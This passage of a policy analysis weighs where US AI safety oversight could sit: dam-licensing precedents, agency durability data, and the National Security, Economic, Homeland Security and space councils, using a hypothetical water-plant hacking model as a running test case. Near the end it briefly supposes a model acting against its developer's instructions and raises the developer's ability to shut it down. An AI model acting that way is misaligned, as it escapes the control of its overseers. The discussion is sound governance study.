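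The cases show that safety staff can have trouble being heard when they share a boss and a budget with the program they oversee, as happened at NASA. Moving those staff elsewhere removes that pressure, but they may keep their old habits, and the officials who still make the decisions can overrule them. The cases therefore do not establish that an agency promoting a technology should never regulate it.

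### Comments, conditions and vetoes

Better evidence comes from dam licensing, where Congress tried putting outside pressure on an agency without splitting it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses hydropower dams that the federal government doesn't own, for up to 50 years at a time. Its main concern has been electricity, and such an agency tends to neglect hard-to-measure problems like a dam's harm to fish. In *Public Agencies as Lobbyists* (2005), J. R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman studied this licensing and modeled wildlife agencies as lobbyists within the government, a model Biber builds on. The wildlife agencies' comments don't bind FERC, but they give Congress information for judging FERC's decisions and press FERC to measure the damage properly.

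By 1992, according to GAO's *Hydroelectric Project Licensing*, a company that wanted a hydroelectric licence had to meet the wildlife and other resource agencies and give them 60 days to ask for studies. It then had to send them a draft application and allow 90 days for review. If FERC rejected a recommendation from the fish and wildlife agencies, it had to explain why.

Congress had strengthened those agencies' position in 1986 with the Electric Consumers Protection Act. *Testing theories of agency behavior* (2001) statistically analysed FERC's decisions on 933 recommendations for 72 dams that received new licences between 1980 and 1996. The act substantially changed FERC's decisions, whereas the arrival of the Clinton administration had a mixed effect. This is stronger evidence than a handful of disasters because it compares hundreds of decisions by one agency whose place in government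 did not change. However, the study measured FERC's decisions, not the number of fish. The act also required FERC to give environmental values equal consideration, so the duty to explain itself cannot account for the whole change.

The Interior Department can do more than advise when a dam stands on certain federal lands. In Escondido Mutual Water Co. v. La Jolla (1984), the Supreme Court held that FERC must include Interior's conditions in the licence and leave the courts to decide whether they are valid, according to a summary by the department's Bureau of Land Management (BLM). In 2005, Congress gave parties to a licensing case the right to demand a trial-type hearing on disputed facts and to propose their own conditions, according to GAO (2010). Biber expects that binding powers generally do more to make an agency meet a minimum standard but also bring more litigation and delay.

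In the water-plant dispute, CAISI's testers could send the secretary of commerce a comment. A rule could require him to give written reasons if he rejected it, and a stronger rule could let the testers set conditions that he had to impose. Requiring written reasons would put almost no burden on the government and would leave a record, which matters when the decision-maker has a reason to want a problem left vague. Binding conditions would need a statute, and a three-week release schedule leaves little time for a trial-type hearing.

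### When presidents bring policy into the White House

An office near the president can reach him quickly, but it usually knows less than the departments do. Presidents have long wanted both speed and knowledge. In 1946 Harold Smith, the budget director, told Truman that a president needed a separate staff to check what his cabinet told him, because cabinet officers' facts were "colored by personal ambitions" and by experience of only one part of the government. Rudalevige (2020), in *Central Clearance as Presidential Management*, uses this story to explain central clearance, in which the budget office sends a department's proposed bill or executive order to the other departments for comment before it goes forward. In 1939 the office handled comments on about 2,400 bills pending in Congress, up from 300 in 1935. Clearance gives a small office without allies in the White House a regular chance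 to object, provided that the budget office includes it.

*Managing the President's Program* (Rudalevige 2002) has the fullest data on where policy gets made. Rudalevige identified 2,796 messages in which presidents asked Congress for legislation between 1949 and 1996, drew a random sample of nearly 400, and used archives and other records to trace who had mainly written each proposal. He then placed the proposals on a scale by origin, from the departments at one end to the White House at the other.

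Once he allowed for the kind of problem each president faced, Rudalevige found little sign of the steady increase in White House control over this work that many scholars had assumed. Presidents tended to bring a proposal into the White House if the issue was new, cut across several departments or involved reorganising the government. They relied more on departments if the subject was complex and if they could trust the experts there, as they more often could when their own party controlled Congress. AI safety is new and crosses departmental lines, which should draw it towards the White House, but it is also highly technical, which should push it back towards the departments. For technical proposals, he expected White House and department staff to share the work.

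Proposals written in the White House were also less likely to pass Congress, even after Rudalevige allowed for their complexity, the president's popularity and the number of seats his party held. He suggests this is because White House staff consult less widely and bypass the working relationships between departments and congressional committees. The best-known example is President Clinton's 1993 health plan, which never became law. About 500 people worked on it under a White House task force that didn't trust the departments even with technical analysis. But Congress did pass the 1958 bill creating NASA, which President Eisenhower's science adviser had drafted, leaving the Pentagon very little time to comment. The finding is a tendency, and it concerns whether bills passed, not whether they were good. It matters mainly for the parts of AI safety authority that need a statute.

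Departments have considerable influence even over documents that only the president signs. In *By Executive Order*, Rudalevige studied more than 500 executive orders from the 1930s onward and found that the vast majority began as agency proposals. An office with its own experts can often write the first draft.

The White House may have gained influence more recently. Nou (2025), in *Presidential Brokering in the Regulatory State*, argues that presidents increasingly rely on the EOP, especially councils such as the NEC, to make regulatory policy as lawsuits multiply and judges defer less to agencies. This need not contradict the earlier findings, which covered legislation through 1996. But it suggests that if Congress ever gives a department the power to license AI models, the White House will take a close interest in how the department writes the rules.

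### How long an office lasts

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) found that 251 of 426 government agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the close of 1997, contrary to political scientists' earlier claim that agencies never die. The share is 59%, although the article prints 62%. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed.

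Much of the risk came from elections. In any given year, an agency was about 67% more likely to end if the president was from a different party than the president in office when it began. War also raised the risk, because presidents reorganize the government to fight. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

Presidents and their appointees still create many agencies without Congress. *Agencies by Presidential Design* (Howell and Lewis, 2002) counts 425 new agencies between 1946 and 1995, only 180 of which were created by legislation. Those 180 lasted 17.6 years on average, compared with 12.1 years for agencies created by department heads and 8.8 years for those created by executive order. These averages are too low, because many of the agencies were still running when the data ended, but the order is probably right. CAISI belongs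 in the middle group, since the Commerce Department set it up on its own.

Agencies closer to the president tended to be shorter-lived. About 49% of the agencies that began with an executive order were in the Executive Office of the President, compared with 10% of those that began with a statute. None of the agencies that presidents or department heads created by order had leaders with fixed terms, while 31% of the statutory ones did. A president who creates an office to help him usually wants to be able to dismiss its head easily, and his successor can then do the same.

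An executive order can still be a useful first step. President Kennedy created the Peace Corps by order in 1961, after Republicans in Congress had dismissed the idea as a "juvenile experiment". By the time Congress considered a statute for it, the Peace Corps had 362 employees in Washington and 600 volunteers in eight countries. Howell and Lewis argue that Congress then had little choice but to keep funding it.

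Lewis (2004) found in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* that a statute raised an agency's chance of lasting 15 years by about 10 to 15 percentage points, and of lasting 50 years by 20 to 30. Agencies also lasted longer if they could bypass the budget office's normal review, if the law required members from both parties, or if their leaders served fixed terms, though the evidence for fixed terms was the weakest. Boards and commissions without such protections did worse than agencies with a single head, which suggests that having more members does not by itself help an agency last.

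Repealing a law is difficult, but Lewis thinks this explains only part of the pattern. Congress changes its views more slowly than the presidency changes hands, so an agency that the president cannot easily steer tends to stay close to what Congress wants, and Congress leaves it alone. He assumes this rather than measuring it, because there is no common scale for the policies of hundreds of agencies. It is also possible that Congress protects agencies that already have strong supporters, who would have kept them alive anyway. Lewis accounts for the kind of work an agency did and for divided government at its creation, but he had no direct measure of how strong its supporters were.

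An office's early years can also give a false sense of security. Daniel Carpenter and Lewis argue in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004) that politicians abolish agencies only after learning something about them, so the risk of abolition need not fall steadily with age. A new AI office might get through its first budget without opposition and face a serious threat of abolition several years later, after officials had seen it delay a popular product.

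An agency's work can continue after the agency is abolished. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it moved the remaining duties to a new board in the Transportation Department. When the Drug Enforcement Administration replaced four older agencies, Lewis's data counted all four as terminations even though drug enforcement had become stronger. An agency can also survive but lose part of its work, as the NSC did in 2018 when it lost its biodefence directorate. Any assessment of an AI safety office's durability should therefore track what happens to its testers, budget and legal powers.

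## Using the National Security Council or the National Economic Council

A president who wants AI safety work to outlast him could give it to the NSC or the NEC, which his successors will probably keep. Neither council can give orders to companies, so the departments would still test and restrict models whichever he chose. But his choice would affect who hears about a dangerous model and how soon.

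### Who would handle the water-plant model

At the NSC, the national security adviser and his staff would convene the meetings on an AI model that can hack into water plants. The directors of national intelligence and the CIA regularly attend the Principals Committee without a vote, so they could immediately tell the cabinet whether foreign hackers were trying to get the model. The secretary of commerce and CAISI's testers would need an invitation to attend.

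One principal's objection can send a case to the president. But the January 2025 White House memorandum also lets the principals settle a matter without him if a statute gives the decision to one of them, as it does for export-control letters. If the chair had invited the secretary of commerce, the secretary could probably decide on a letter under this rule, and the president might never see what the testers found.

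At the NEC, the director would convene the meetings. President Clinton's 1993 order put the secretaries of the treasury, commerce and energy on the council, along with the national security adviser and the president's science adviser, but not the secretary of defense. CAISI's department, Commerce, would therefore attend by right. The intelligence agencies have no seat and would need an invitation. The order has no equivalent of the NSC's rule on dissent, so what reaches the president depends heavily on the director.

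### Intelligence, paperwork and wars

Congress created the NSC in the National Security Act of 1947. Lawmakers thought that better sharing of information might have prevented the attack on Pearl Harbor, according to Kelly Adams-Smith, who helped run the council's paperwork and meetings from 2011 to 2013. They also disliked that President Roosevelt had kept Vice President Harry Truman ignorant of the atomic bomb project. The act contains little detail about how the council should work, but Congress has occasionally added to it, for example by giving the director of the White House pandemic office a seat. Congress could create a seat for an AI official in the same way.

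The National Security Council's (NSC's) main advantage in overseeing AI is its link to the intelligence agencies. Whether to delay a model can depend on secret information, such as how close a foreign laboratory is to building an equivalent. Staff on loan from the CIA and the Pentagon know what their agencies can find out and whom to ask. Julia Curlee estimates in *The Purge* (2026) that this knowledge takes 12 to 18 months to acquire on the job. Curlee was the NSC's acting senior director for intelligence programmes until the White House dismissed her in April 2025.

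The NSC clears documents slowly. Troy recalls from his time in government that it had about 240 staff and had to clear every document through multiple directorates and subdirectorates. The domestic and economic councils cleared theirs fairly quickly. A paper on the water-plant model might need approval from staff responsible for cybersecurity, technology, China and intelligence, but the company plans to release the model in three weeks. A smaller NSC would clear papers faster, but it would have fewer people to catch mistakes.

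A national security adviser would also have to deal with wars, and he will nearly always put a war ahead of a report from an AI laboratory, usually rightly. In January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and on February 28 the United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran. Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials that spring, but by May preparations for President Trump's summit in Beijing were helping to delay a federal response, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*.

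### What happened when the staff ran an operation

In 1985 and 1986, members of the NSC staff helped arrange secret sales of American missiles to Iran, hoping to free hostages in Lebanon. They sent some of the profits to the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, although Congress had barred military aid to the rebels. The secretaries of state and defense had opposed the arms sales, and the staff kept much of the operation from them. The press exposed the sales in November 1986.

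The NSC staff were supposed to tell the president what the departments thought, but in the Iran-Contra affair they ran a policy that two of the most important departments opposed. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, later testified that he had deliberately not told President Reagan about the money for the Contras. In 1987 a commission led by former senator John Tower recommended that the adviser act as an honest broker, that the council have its own legal adviser and that its staff stay out of operations. Reagan accepted all of these recommendations, but the commission advised against putting them into law, so the reforms last only as long as presidents want them. In 2025 the White House folded the legal adviser's post into the White House Counsel's Office, according to Curlee.

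NSC staff who negotiated privately with an AI developer over a release date would have a similar problem, because they would later have to give the president an impartial account of their own deal. Such negotiations could also weaken the council's legal claim to keep its records closed.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* uses a safer arrangement for protecting the government's military and intelligence computer systems. An NSC staff member chairs a committee with members from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the budget office and the National Security Agency. The committee issues directives that agencies must obey, but it relies on its members' legal powers to do so, and the National Security Agency supplies its permanent staff. A committee on AI could work in much the same way, with an NSC chair to settle disputes and testers from Commerce and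 the intelligence agencies. It could bind the government's own users of AI, but it would need a statute to bind developers.

### The biodefence directorate

The NSC has tried giving a technical danger its own unit. The Obama administration set up a Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, in 2016 according to Wikipedia's article *United States National Security Council*. In May 2018 national security adviser John Bolton dissolved the directorate and moved its work into a larger one that also covered weapons of mass destruction. The head of the dissolved directorate, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, left the White House.

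When COVID-19 reached the United States in 2020, critics blamed this decision for part of the slow response. Beth Cameron, the directorate's first head, made this argument in the Washington Post that March. Tim Morrison, who had led the combined directorate, replied in the same newspaper that the White House had kept the work when it merged the teams, and that related experts were stronger together.

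Both accounts could be true. Staff who worked on biological threats stayed, but the NSC no longer had a senior official whose only job was pandemics. It is much harder to say whether this led to more deaths. According to Bob Woodward's book *Rage*, national security adviser Robert O'Brien warned Trump on January 28, 2020 that the virus would be the biggest national security threat of his presidency. A separate directorate could hardly have given a stronger warning. It might have done more good in 2018 and 2019 by checking whether the country had enough masks and tests, the kind of dull work that a busy council tends to drop.

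President Biden restored the directorate in January 2021. Troy doesn't say which side was right about 2018, but he argues that moving the work back and forth confuses the career officials who have to respond to an outbreak. An AI directorate would be just as easy to merge, because a national security adviser can reorganize the council's staff without asking Congress.

### The cuts of 2025

The NSC has also lost much of the staff who would handle AI. On January 22, 2025, the White House told 160 officials on loan to clear their desks. On April 2 it dismissed several senior directors, including the one for technology, after an outside activist gave Trump a list of supposed enemies in his administration. NPR's *Trump shrinks National Security Council in major foreign policy shakeup* (2025) reports that the White House cut the staff again in late May, giving some officials 30 minutes to leave.

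Estimates of the remaining staff differ. Curlee counts fewer than 50 policy experts in June 2025, compared with 186 policy staff at the end of Biden's term and a peak of 222 under Obama. A source told NPR that the council would be about as large as at the end of Trump's first term, when Curlee counts roughly 119. Curlee and the source may be counting different people. The White House later hired some staff back, as Sullivan, Lai and Drozdiak (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Restaffs National Security Council After Cutting Its Size*, so June 2025 may have been the low point.

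Officials defended the cuts in Axios' *Trump, Rubio take aim at National Security Council's "Deep State"* (2025). They said that layers of committees slowed decisions, and that Trump's cabinet members got on well and didn't need a referee. They gave the example of Trump's announcement that he would end sanctions on Syria, after which the secretaries told their deputies to carry out the decision.

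The argument has some force for decisions that start with the president, but the first person to notice a dangerous model will probably be a tester several levels below the cabinet. One official also conceded that a president might need the old process if his departments were fighting each other. Departments were fighting over AI, and by May 2026 disagreements between officials, including one over whether Commerce or the intelligence agencies should test models, had stalled an executive order.

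Curlee says the lower-level meetings that lapsed in 2025 had not resumed by July 2026. She lost her job in the cuts and strongly opposes them, but Adams-Smith, who had left the council long before, also describes the process as broken. Both object to Rubio serving as both secretary of state and national security adviser. Only Henry Kissinger had held both posts before, and President Ford removed him as adviser. In Trump's first term, Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, refused to hold both because he thought the adviser had to be a neutral arbiter between cabinet members.

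### From Biden's memorandum to Trump's

President Biden gave the NSC a formal role in AI safety on October 24, 2024. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, made the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, the developers' main contact for voluntary testing. Within 180 days, the institute had to try to test at least two frontier models before their release and share the risks it found with the national security adviser. It also had to report to the president, through the adviser, at least once a year on what its tests had found and whether the developers' fixes worked. This gave the institute a formal way to reach the president, but an annual report would usually arrive too late to affect a release.

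NSM-25 also created an AI National Security Coordination Group of chief AI officers from 11 departments and agencies. The officers from the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence chaired it together. The group was supposed to align the rules under which national security agencies bought, approved and used AI, and it had little to do with dangerous public releases. Commerce was not a founding member. The deadline for forming the group was December 8, 2024, six weeks before Biden left office, so it had almost no time to show results under him.

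Trump replaced NSM-25 on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives most of the work to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

| Who | Main tasks under NSPM-11 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Update its directive on autonomous weapons | 90 days |
| Committee on National Security Systems and the budget office | Write a policy for governing AI in national security systems | 90 days |
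| President's science adviser and the budget office | Plan secure computing and an AI test range | 90 days |
| Defense, Energy, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency | Help willing companies protect their models from theft | 120 days |
| Defense, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency | Write a strategy for managing AI risks, and standard methods for testing AI | 120 days |
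| Office of Personnel Management, with Homeland Security | Start a reserve of outside AI experts | 120 days |
| Director of national intelligence | Give priority to collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI | Ongoing |

The national security adviser has only a small role. He and three other officials review the risk strategy before publication, and he receives notice when an agency keeps a contract that the memorandum would otherwise require it to end. The president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director review the test methods. The public text creates no successor to the coordination group, gives no task to Commerce or the NEC, and drops the testers' annual report to the president. It defines "AI incident response" but assigns that work to no one. A classified annex may fill some of these gaps.

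Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from prioritizing caution to prioritizing adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, says the new text only "pays lip service" to civil liberties, though the memorandum does require AI systems to be reliable and controllable. These requirements protect the soldiers and analysts who use the systems, but they don't cover a commercial model that helps someone attack a water plant.

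### The National Economic Council and the missing number

The NEC began as an attempt to copy the NSC. President George H. W. Bush had complained that economic advice, unlike advice from the NSC, didn't reach him in a memo with each adviser's view. Clinton created the NEC on January 25, 1993, five days after taking office, to bring Treasury, Commerce, the budget office and the trade office into one process. He modeled it on the NSC as Brent Scowcroft had run it for Bush. Scowcroft stayed out of public view, gave every department a fair hearing and brought the president several options.

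Robert Rubin, the first NEC director, mostly kept to this model, though some cabinet members still went around him. Lawrence Summers departed from it in December 2008, shortly before he became President Obama's NEC director. With the economy collapsing, Christina Romer, the incoming chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, favoured a stimulus of about $1.2 trillion, but Summers wanted a smaller one. Ryan Lizza reported in The New Yorker that Summers's memo to Obama set out packages of $550 billion and $890 billion and left out Romer's figure.

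Summers may have judged correctly what Congress would accept, since it passed a package of about $787 billion two months later. But the choice between a better plan and one more likely to pass was Obama's to make. The same thing could easily happen to a warning about AI. If CAISI recommended a six-month delay and the NEC director thought the industry would never accept it, he could send the president a factually accurate memo that offered only a choice between two weeks and four.

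Gary Cohn, Trump's first NEC director, went further and more than once took papers off the president's desk that would have pulled the United States out of trade agreements, Troy writes. Many economists were probably glad he did. But an NEC director who can remove a document because he thinks it would hurt the economy could do the same with a request to delay a profitable model.

### Hassett's comparison with drug approval

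The best-known AI proposal from the NEC was for tighter control. In May 2026 its director, Kevin Hassett, told Fox Business that the White House was studying an executive order on new models. He said models that might create vulnerabilities would be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Axios' *Behind Washington's AI safety pivot*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug as safe and effective before a company can sell it in the United States, so Hassett was describing something close to a licensing system.

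That night Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, posted that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" and wanted the safest technology deployed quickly. Sacks, the former AI adviser, said the real problem was that Chinese and other models would soon have advanced hacking abilities too. Axios reported that Hassett then told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs". Trump's June order kept testing voluntary.

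Hassett's statement is evidence that economic advisers don't always put growth first. It also shows how little an NEC director can do alone. He described a policy that his colleagues hadn't agreed to and that would have needed a new statute, then backed away from it within days. Wiles, rather than either council, coordinated the departments on AI for much of 2026, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*.

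### A deputy who works for both councils

The NSC and the NEC both claimed international economics. Under Clinton, their staffs argued over who should brief the president for foreign trips and who could see the papers. The NEC wanted to show drafts to every interested department, while the NSC preferred to keep sensitive ones to a few people. George W. Bush appointed a deputy for international economics who reported to both the national security adviser and the NEC director. He called it a way to make sure "the economic people don't run off with foreign policy ...". Later presidents of both parties kept the post, and Troy considers it a success.

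A shared deputy for AI could chair the meetings on the water-plant model and send the president one memo with both the intelligence on possible attackers and the cost of a delay. This would need no new law and almost no new rules. The 2025 White House memorandum already lets the national security adviser hand the chair of the Principals Committee to a senior official from another policy council, or share it with that official. The adviser's principal deputy can do the same one level below. The shared deputy could then invite Commerce to every AI meeting.

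A deputy who reports to the heads of both councils can't overrule either of them, and if they disagree, the deputy may write a memo too balanced to be useful. The deputy also can't stop disputes that start outside the two councils. Trade policy in Trump's first term was chaotic even though the shared post existed, because the main opponent of NEC director Gary Cohn, Peter Navarro, ran a separate White House trade office. The job would also be nearly impossible without a few staff who can understand AI test reports, and neither council has many such people now.

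### How the councils do on the five tests

| Test | National Security Council | National Economic Council |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the president | Good on paper, since one principal's dissent can send a case up. Testers and Commerce need the chair's invitation | Good for the director. No rule guarantees that a dissent gets past him |
| Mission conflict | Moderate. Some members want to use the same models for defence and spying | High. A delay has a visible cost in jobs and investment |
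| Expertise | Strong on foreign threats, weak on testing models, and dependent on loans | Strong on markets. About 30 staff, few of whom could check a developer's claims |
| Legal powers | None over companies | None over companies |
| Durability | A statute protects the council but none of its directorates | An executive order, which every president since 1993 has kept |

The NSC is better suited than the NEC to decide what to do about hacking and biological weapons, if it has the staff. Its rules protect dissent better, and its members can learn who might misuse a model. The memo to the president should also include the NEC's view, because delaying a widely used model can do real damage, but the NEC director shouldn't decide alone what the president reads.

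### The case for using them, and the risk to safety

Existing councils can start work immediately because they have secure rooms, cleared staff and procedures that departments understand, whereas a new body would spend months arguing over its membership. They can also weigh AI against the other policy areas it affects. A decision to hold back a model may change negotiations with China, the defence of the power grid and a company's share price, and a separate AI council would need the officials who handle those matters anyway. Troy concludes from the history of the policy councils that presidents should create new ones sparingly, because each addition brings new disputes over jurisdiction. He is a veteran of the system he defends, but the repeated reorganisation of biodefence supports his conclusion.

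The argument against using either council is that safety would always come second to another priority. The first aim of NSPM-11 is to get the most advanced models to national security staff "without delay". It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which the armed forces depend. A commander could reasonably demand this, but a safety official might want the developer to be able to shut down a model that started acting against instructions. The NSC would probably side with the commander.

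The NSC's handling of software flaws gives some reason for optimism, because security officials do sometimes give up a useful spying tool to protect the public. When an intelligence agency finds a flaw it could use for spying, officials in a process led by the NSC decide whether to tell the manufacturer, which makes the public safer, or keep the flaw secret. The National Security Agency said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its own internal review. It didn't say how long it had used those flaws before disclosing them, or how serious the undisclosed ones were.

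The risk at the NEC is more straightforward because its director is responsible for economic growth. NSM-25 gave him one substantial task, which was to assess the American AI industry's competitive advantages and recommend ways to protect them. Yet individual officials don't always follow their departments' interests. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked behind the scenes for some oversight of AI, while Emil Michael at the Pentagon was wary of anything that might slow development. Bessent had a practical reason to worry about hacking because he is responsible for the banks' stability.

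Neither council has a member with as much reason to worry about a model that acts against its developer's instructions as about a foreign hacker or a financial loss. The CIA can report on a hacker, and worried bankers will contact the treasury secretary, but a model can act this way without any foreign involvement and may cause no loss until the danger is serious. The problem would probably reach either council's agenda only if the president had told someone to put it there.

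## Creating a dedicated council

A president could keep AI on the White House agenda by creating a policy council that deals only with AI. Presidents have created such councils for homeland security, for space and, briefly, for AI. Congress has passed statutes for the homeland security and space councils, but neither has its own staff today.

### The Homeland Security Council

President George W. Bush created the Homeland Security Council (HSC) by Executive Order 13228 on October 8, 2001, four weeks after the September 11 attacks. Its first head, former Pennsylvania governor Tom Ridge, had cabinet rank and needed no Senate confirmation. Congress wrote the council into the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which also created the Department of Homeland Security. The members named in that law are the president, the vice president, the attorney general and the secretaries of defense and homeland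 security, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *National Security Council and Homeland Security Council*.

Troy, who worked with the HSC under Bush, says it had 120 staff, about four times as many as the domestic or economic council, and that the NSC had 240. The NSC figure is doubtful because the two staffs totaled about 240 when President Obama combined them in 2009, according to Benton's *Obama Integrates Security Councils, Adds New Offices*. Troy may have used the combined figure for the NSC alone, or the two counts may be based on different definitions of staff.

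Troy also remembers that the HSC couldn't decide what kind of council to be. It wanted to be small and quick, like the domestic and economic councils, but it also copied the NSC's layers of career officials on loan. Political appointees on the domestic and economic councils can push departments hard because their promotions don't depend on good relations with those departments. An AI council would face the same choice between career specialists, who are more likely to understand test results, and political appointees, who are more likely to be able to hurry a cabinet secretary.

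After Hurricane Katrina hit the Gulf coast on August 29, 2005, the HSC led the White House response at first because it oversaw the work of the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The Domestic Policy Council took over as the problems turned to housing, welfare payments and public health, and the NEC followed when attention moved to economic recovery. Troy attended a meeting of deputies where the NEC director, Al Hubbard, said he was now in charge and the deputy secretary of homeland security, Michael Jackson, asked Hubbard who he was.

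Changing the lead was defensible, because economists know more than emergency managers about reviving a city's businesses. But Jackson had never met the man taking over, which suggests that nobody had prepared the handover. If someone used an AI model to attack water plants, the response could similarly move from computer defence to drinking water to compensation. An AI council would have the same problem if its charter covered the model but left open who would deal with the damage.

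The HSC did better after Katrina. Its head, Frances Townsend, led the White House review of the response to the hurricane, which produced 125 recommendations in February 2006. An official with no standing responsibility for disasters might have received less cooperation from the departments.

### Ridge's case against the merger

In February 2009, Obama ordered a study of the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, with findings due on April 23. *The Homeland Security Council*, a policy brief from that spring, points out that his directive already called homeland security "indistinguishable from National Security". In May he merged the two staffs under the national security adviser, James Jones. The homeland security adviser, John Brennan, now had to report through Jones.

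Ridge had opposed the idea at a Senate hearing on February 12. In *Written Testimony of the Honorable Thomas J. Ridge* (2009), he argued that the Department of Homeland Security was still young and needed an independent ally in the White House. The NSC was already dealing with Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Middle East. It also had little experience with state governments or private companies, which by his figure owned 85% of the country's critical infrastructure.

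Biosecurity was his main example. Homeland Security assessed the threats, Health and Human Services developed medicines, the Pentagon ran its own research, and the Centers for Disease Control looked after the stockpiles. Without close coordination from the White House, he said, these programmes would pursue different goals on different timetables. AI testing is similarly split among Commerce, Energy and the National Security Agency.

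Ridge was defending an office he had founded, but he called its staff "quite slim" and said it lacked the power to lead. He wanted more staff, including some with experience in state and local government, and a seat for the secretary of homeland security at NSC meetings that touched on the department's work. Neither he nor his successor, Michael Chertoff, had been given such a seat. Stockton (2009), in *Reform, Don't Merge, the Homeland Security Council*, also favoured reform over merger.

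Locher (2009), who ran a project on reforming the national security system, told the same hearing that it was a mistake to draw a bright line between national and homeland security. He wanted one council, with safeguards to keep homeland issues from being neglected. Lieberman, the committee's chairman, worried that states and cities would find it harder to reach the White House because dealing with outsiders was not in the NSC's "DNA" (*Opening Statement of Chairman Joseph Lieberman*).

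Later events support Ridge in part. Brennan had plenty of influence after the merger, but in large part because Obama trusted him. Tom Bossert, who held the same post under President Trump, left in April 2018, the day after John Bolton started as national security adviser, and Bolton dissolved the biodefence directorate a month later. But the secretary of homeland security got a regular seat on the NSC, as Ridge had asked, and kept it until 2025. No one can say how a separate council would have done over the same years.

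### What the later orders changed

The orders show much smaller changes to the two councils after 2009 than Troy describes. Troy writes that Trump separated them and Biden merged them again.

The White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council* (2017), signed on January 28, let the homeland security adviser set the Homeland Security Council's (HSC) agenda but kept "a single NSC staff" for both councils. In early April, the White House replaced it with *Organization of the National Security Council, the Homeland Security Council, and Subcommittees*, which let the homeland security adviser run HSC business only at the national security adviser's "sole discretion".

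Biden didn't formally reverse any of this. John Bellinger (2021), who had been the NSC's legal adviser under Bush, observed in *National Security Memorandum 2* that Biden's first order on the NSC left out the organisation of the HSC, though it let the homeland adviser chair meetings on homeland issues.

Trump's January 2025 memorandum gave the homeland adviser more authority. The NSC now meets as the HSC on subjects that the two advisers have agreed in advance, and the homeland adviser sets the agenda and chooses who attends those meetings. Akin Gump's *President Trump Changes National Security Council to Align with New Priorities* (2025) describes this as merging the councils on those topics. The Institute for Global Affairs connects the change with a proposal in Project 2025, a conservative plan for Trump's second term, to consolidate the councils' functions. But the councils had shared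 a staff since 2009, so there was little left to merge, and the 2025 cuts to the NSC staff also affected the HSC.

Troy's chart of the councils also gives only the 2001 executive order as the HSC's origin and leaves out the 2002 act, which offers the most useful lesson for AI. That act has kept the HSC in existence, with a list of members, for more than 20 years, but it did not protect the council's separate staff, which lasted less than eight years.

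A president could also use the HSC without a new law. The two advisers could agree that dangerous AI models are a homeland security subject. The water-plant case would then go to a meeting where the homeland adviser presides and the secretary of homeland security votes. The secretary of commerce would still need an invitation, and the national security adviser could keep AI off the HSC's list by refusing to agree.

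### Three lives of the space council

Congress created the first space council in 1958, in the same act that created NASA, to coordinate civilian and military work in space. President Eisenhower chaired it, rarely used it and asked Congress in 1960 to abolish it. President Kennedy kept it and put Vice President Lyndon Johnson in charge. After the Soviet Union sent the first human into space in April 1961, the council recommended a crewed landing on the Moon, and Kennedy proposed one to Congress the following month.

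The council never had that much influence again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Space Council* (2016). Kennedy turned to his science adviser and the head of NASA, whom he knew well. Johnson's vice president, Hubert Humphrey, seems to have had little interest in space. By 1969 the council had no dedicated staff, and Nixon abolished it in 1973.

From 1982 the NSC coordinated space policy instead, which also drew complaints. Critics called it slow, secretive and too focused on the military, and some said senior officials sent subordinates who couldn't commit their departments. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, Congress was unhappy with how long the White House took to respond and tried to require a space council. President Reagan vetoed the bill as an interference with his freedom to organise his own office. Congress then passed a looser version,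 which Reagan signed in November 1988, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *A Second Trump National Space Council Would Be Busy*.

The new law let the president choose the members but required the vice president to chair the council. It also limited the staff to seven people (US Code, *National Space Council*, 1999). The *National Space Council Authorization Act of 1990* allowed the council $1.2 million for that year.

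Those few people had surprising influence under Vice President Dan Quayle. They were the main force behind President George H. W. Bush's 1989 plan to return to the Moon and then go to Mars. When NASA's response disappointed them, they assembled outside experts to look for alternatives, and in 1990 they started a broad review of the civilian space programme, led by Norman Augustine, an aerospace executive. They then persuaded Quayle and Bush to replace NASA's administrator, Richard Truly, and helped to choose his successor, Daniel Goldin.

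Senior NASA officials strongly resented the council's involvement in their daily management. The council was in some ways overstepping the role of a coordinating body, although NASA had given it reason to be impatient. Congress mostly refused to fund the Moon and Mars plan, so the council's more lasting achievement was probably replacing NASA's administrator with Goldin, who served for almost ten years under three presidents.

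The council was much less active on military space. Keith Hall, an assistant secretary of the Air Force, testified in 1998 that it had provided a forum but hadn't solved the basic problem that each agency had its own money and jurisdiction. An AI council might show the same imbalance. It could easily pressure CAISI, a small unit in a civilian department, but pressuring the Pentagon would be much harder.

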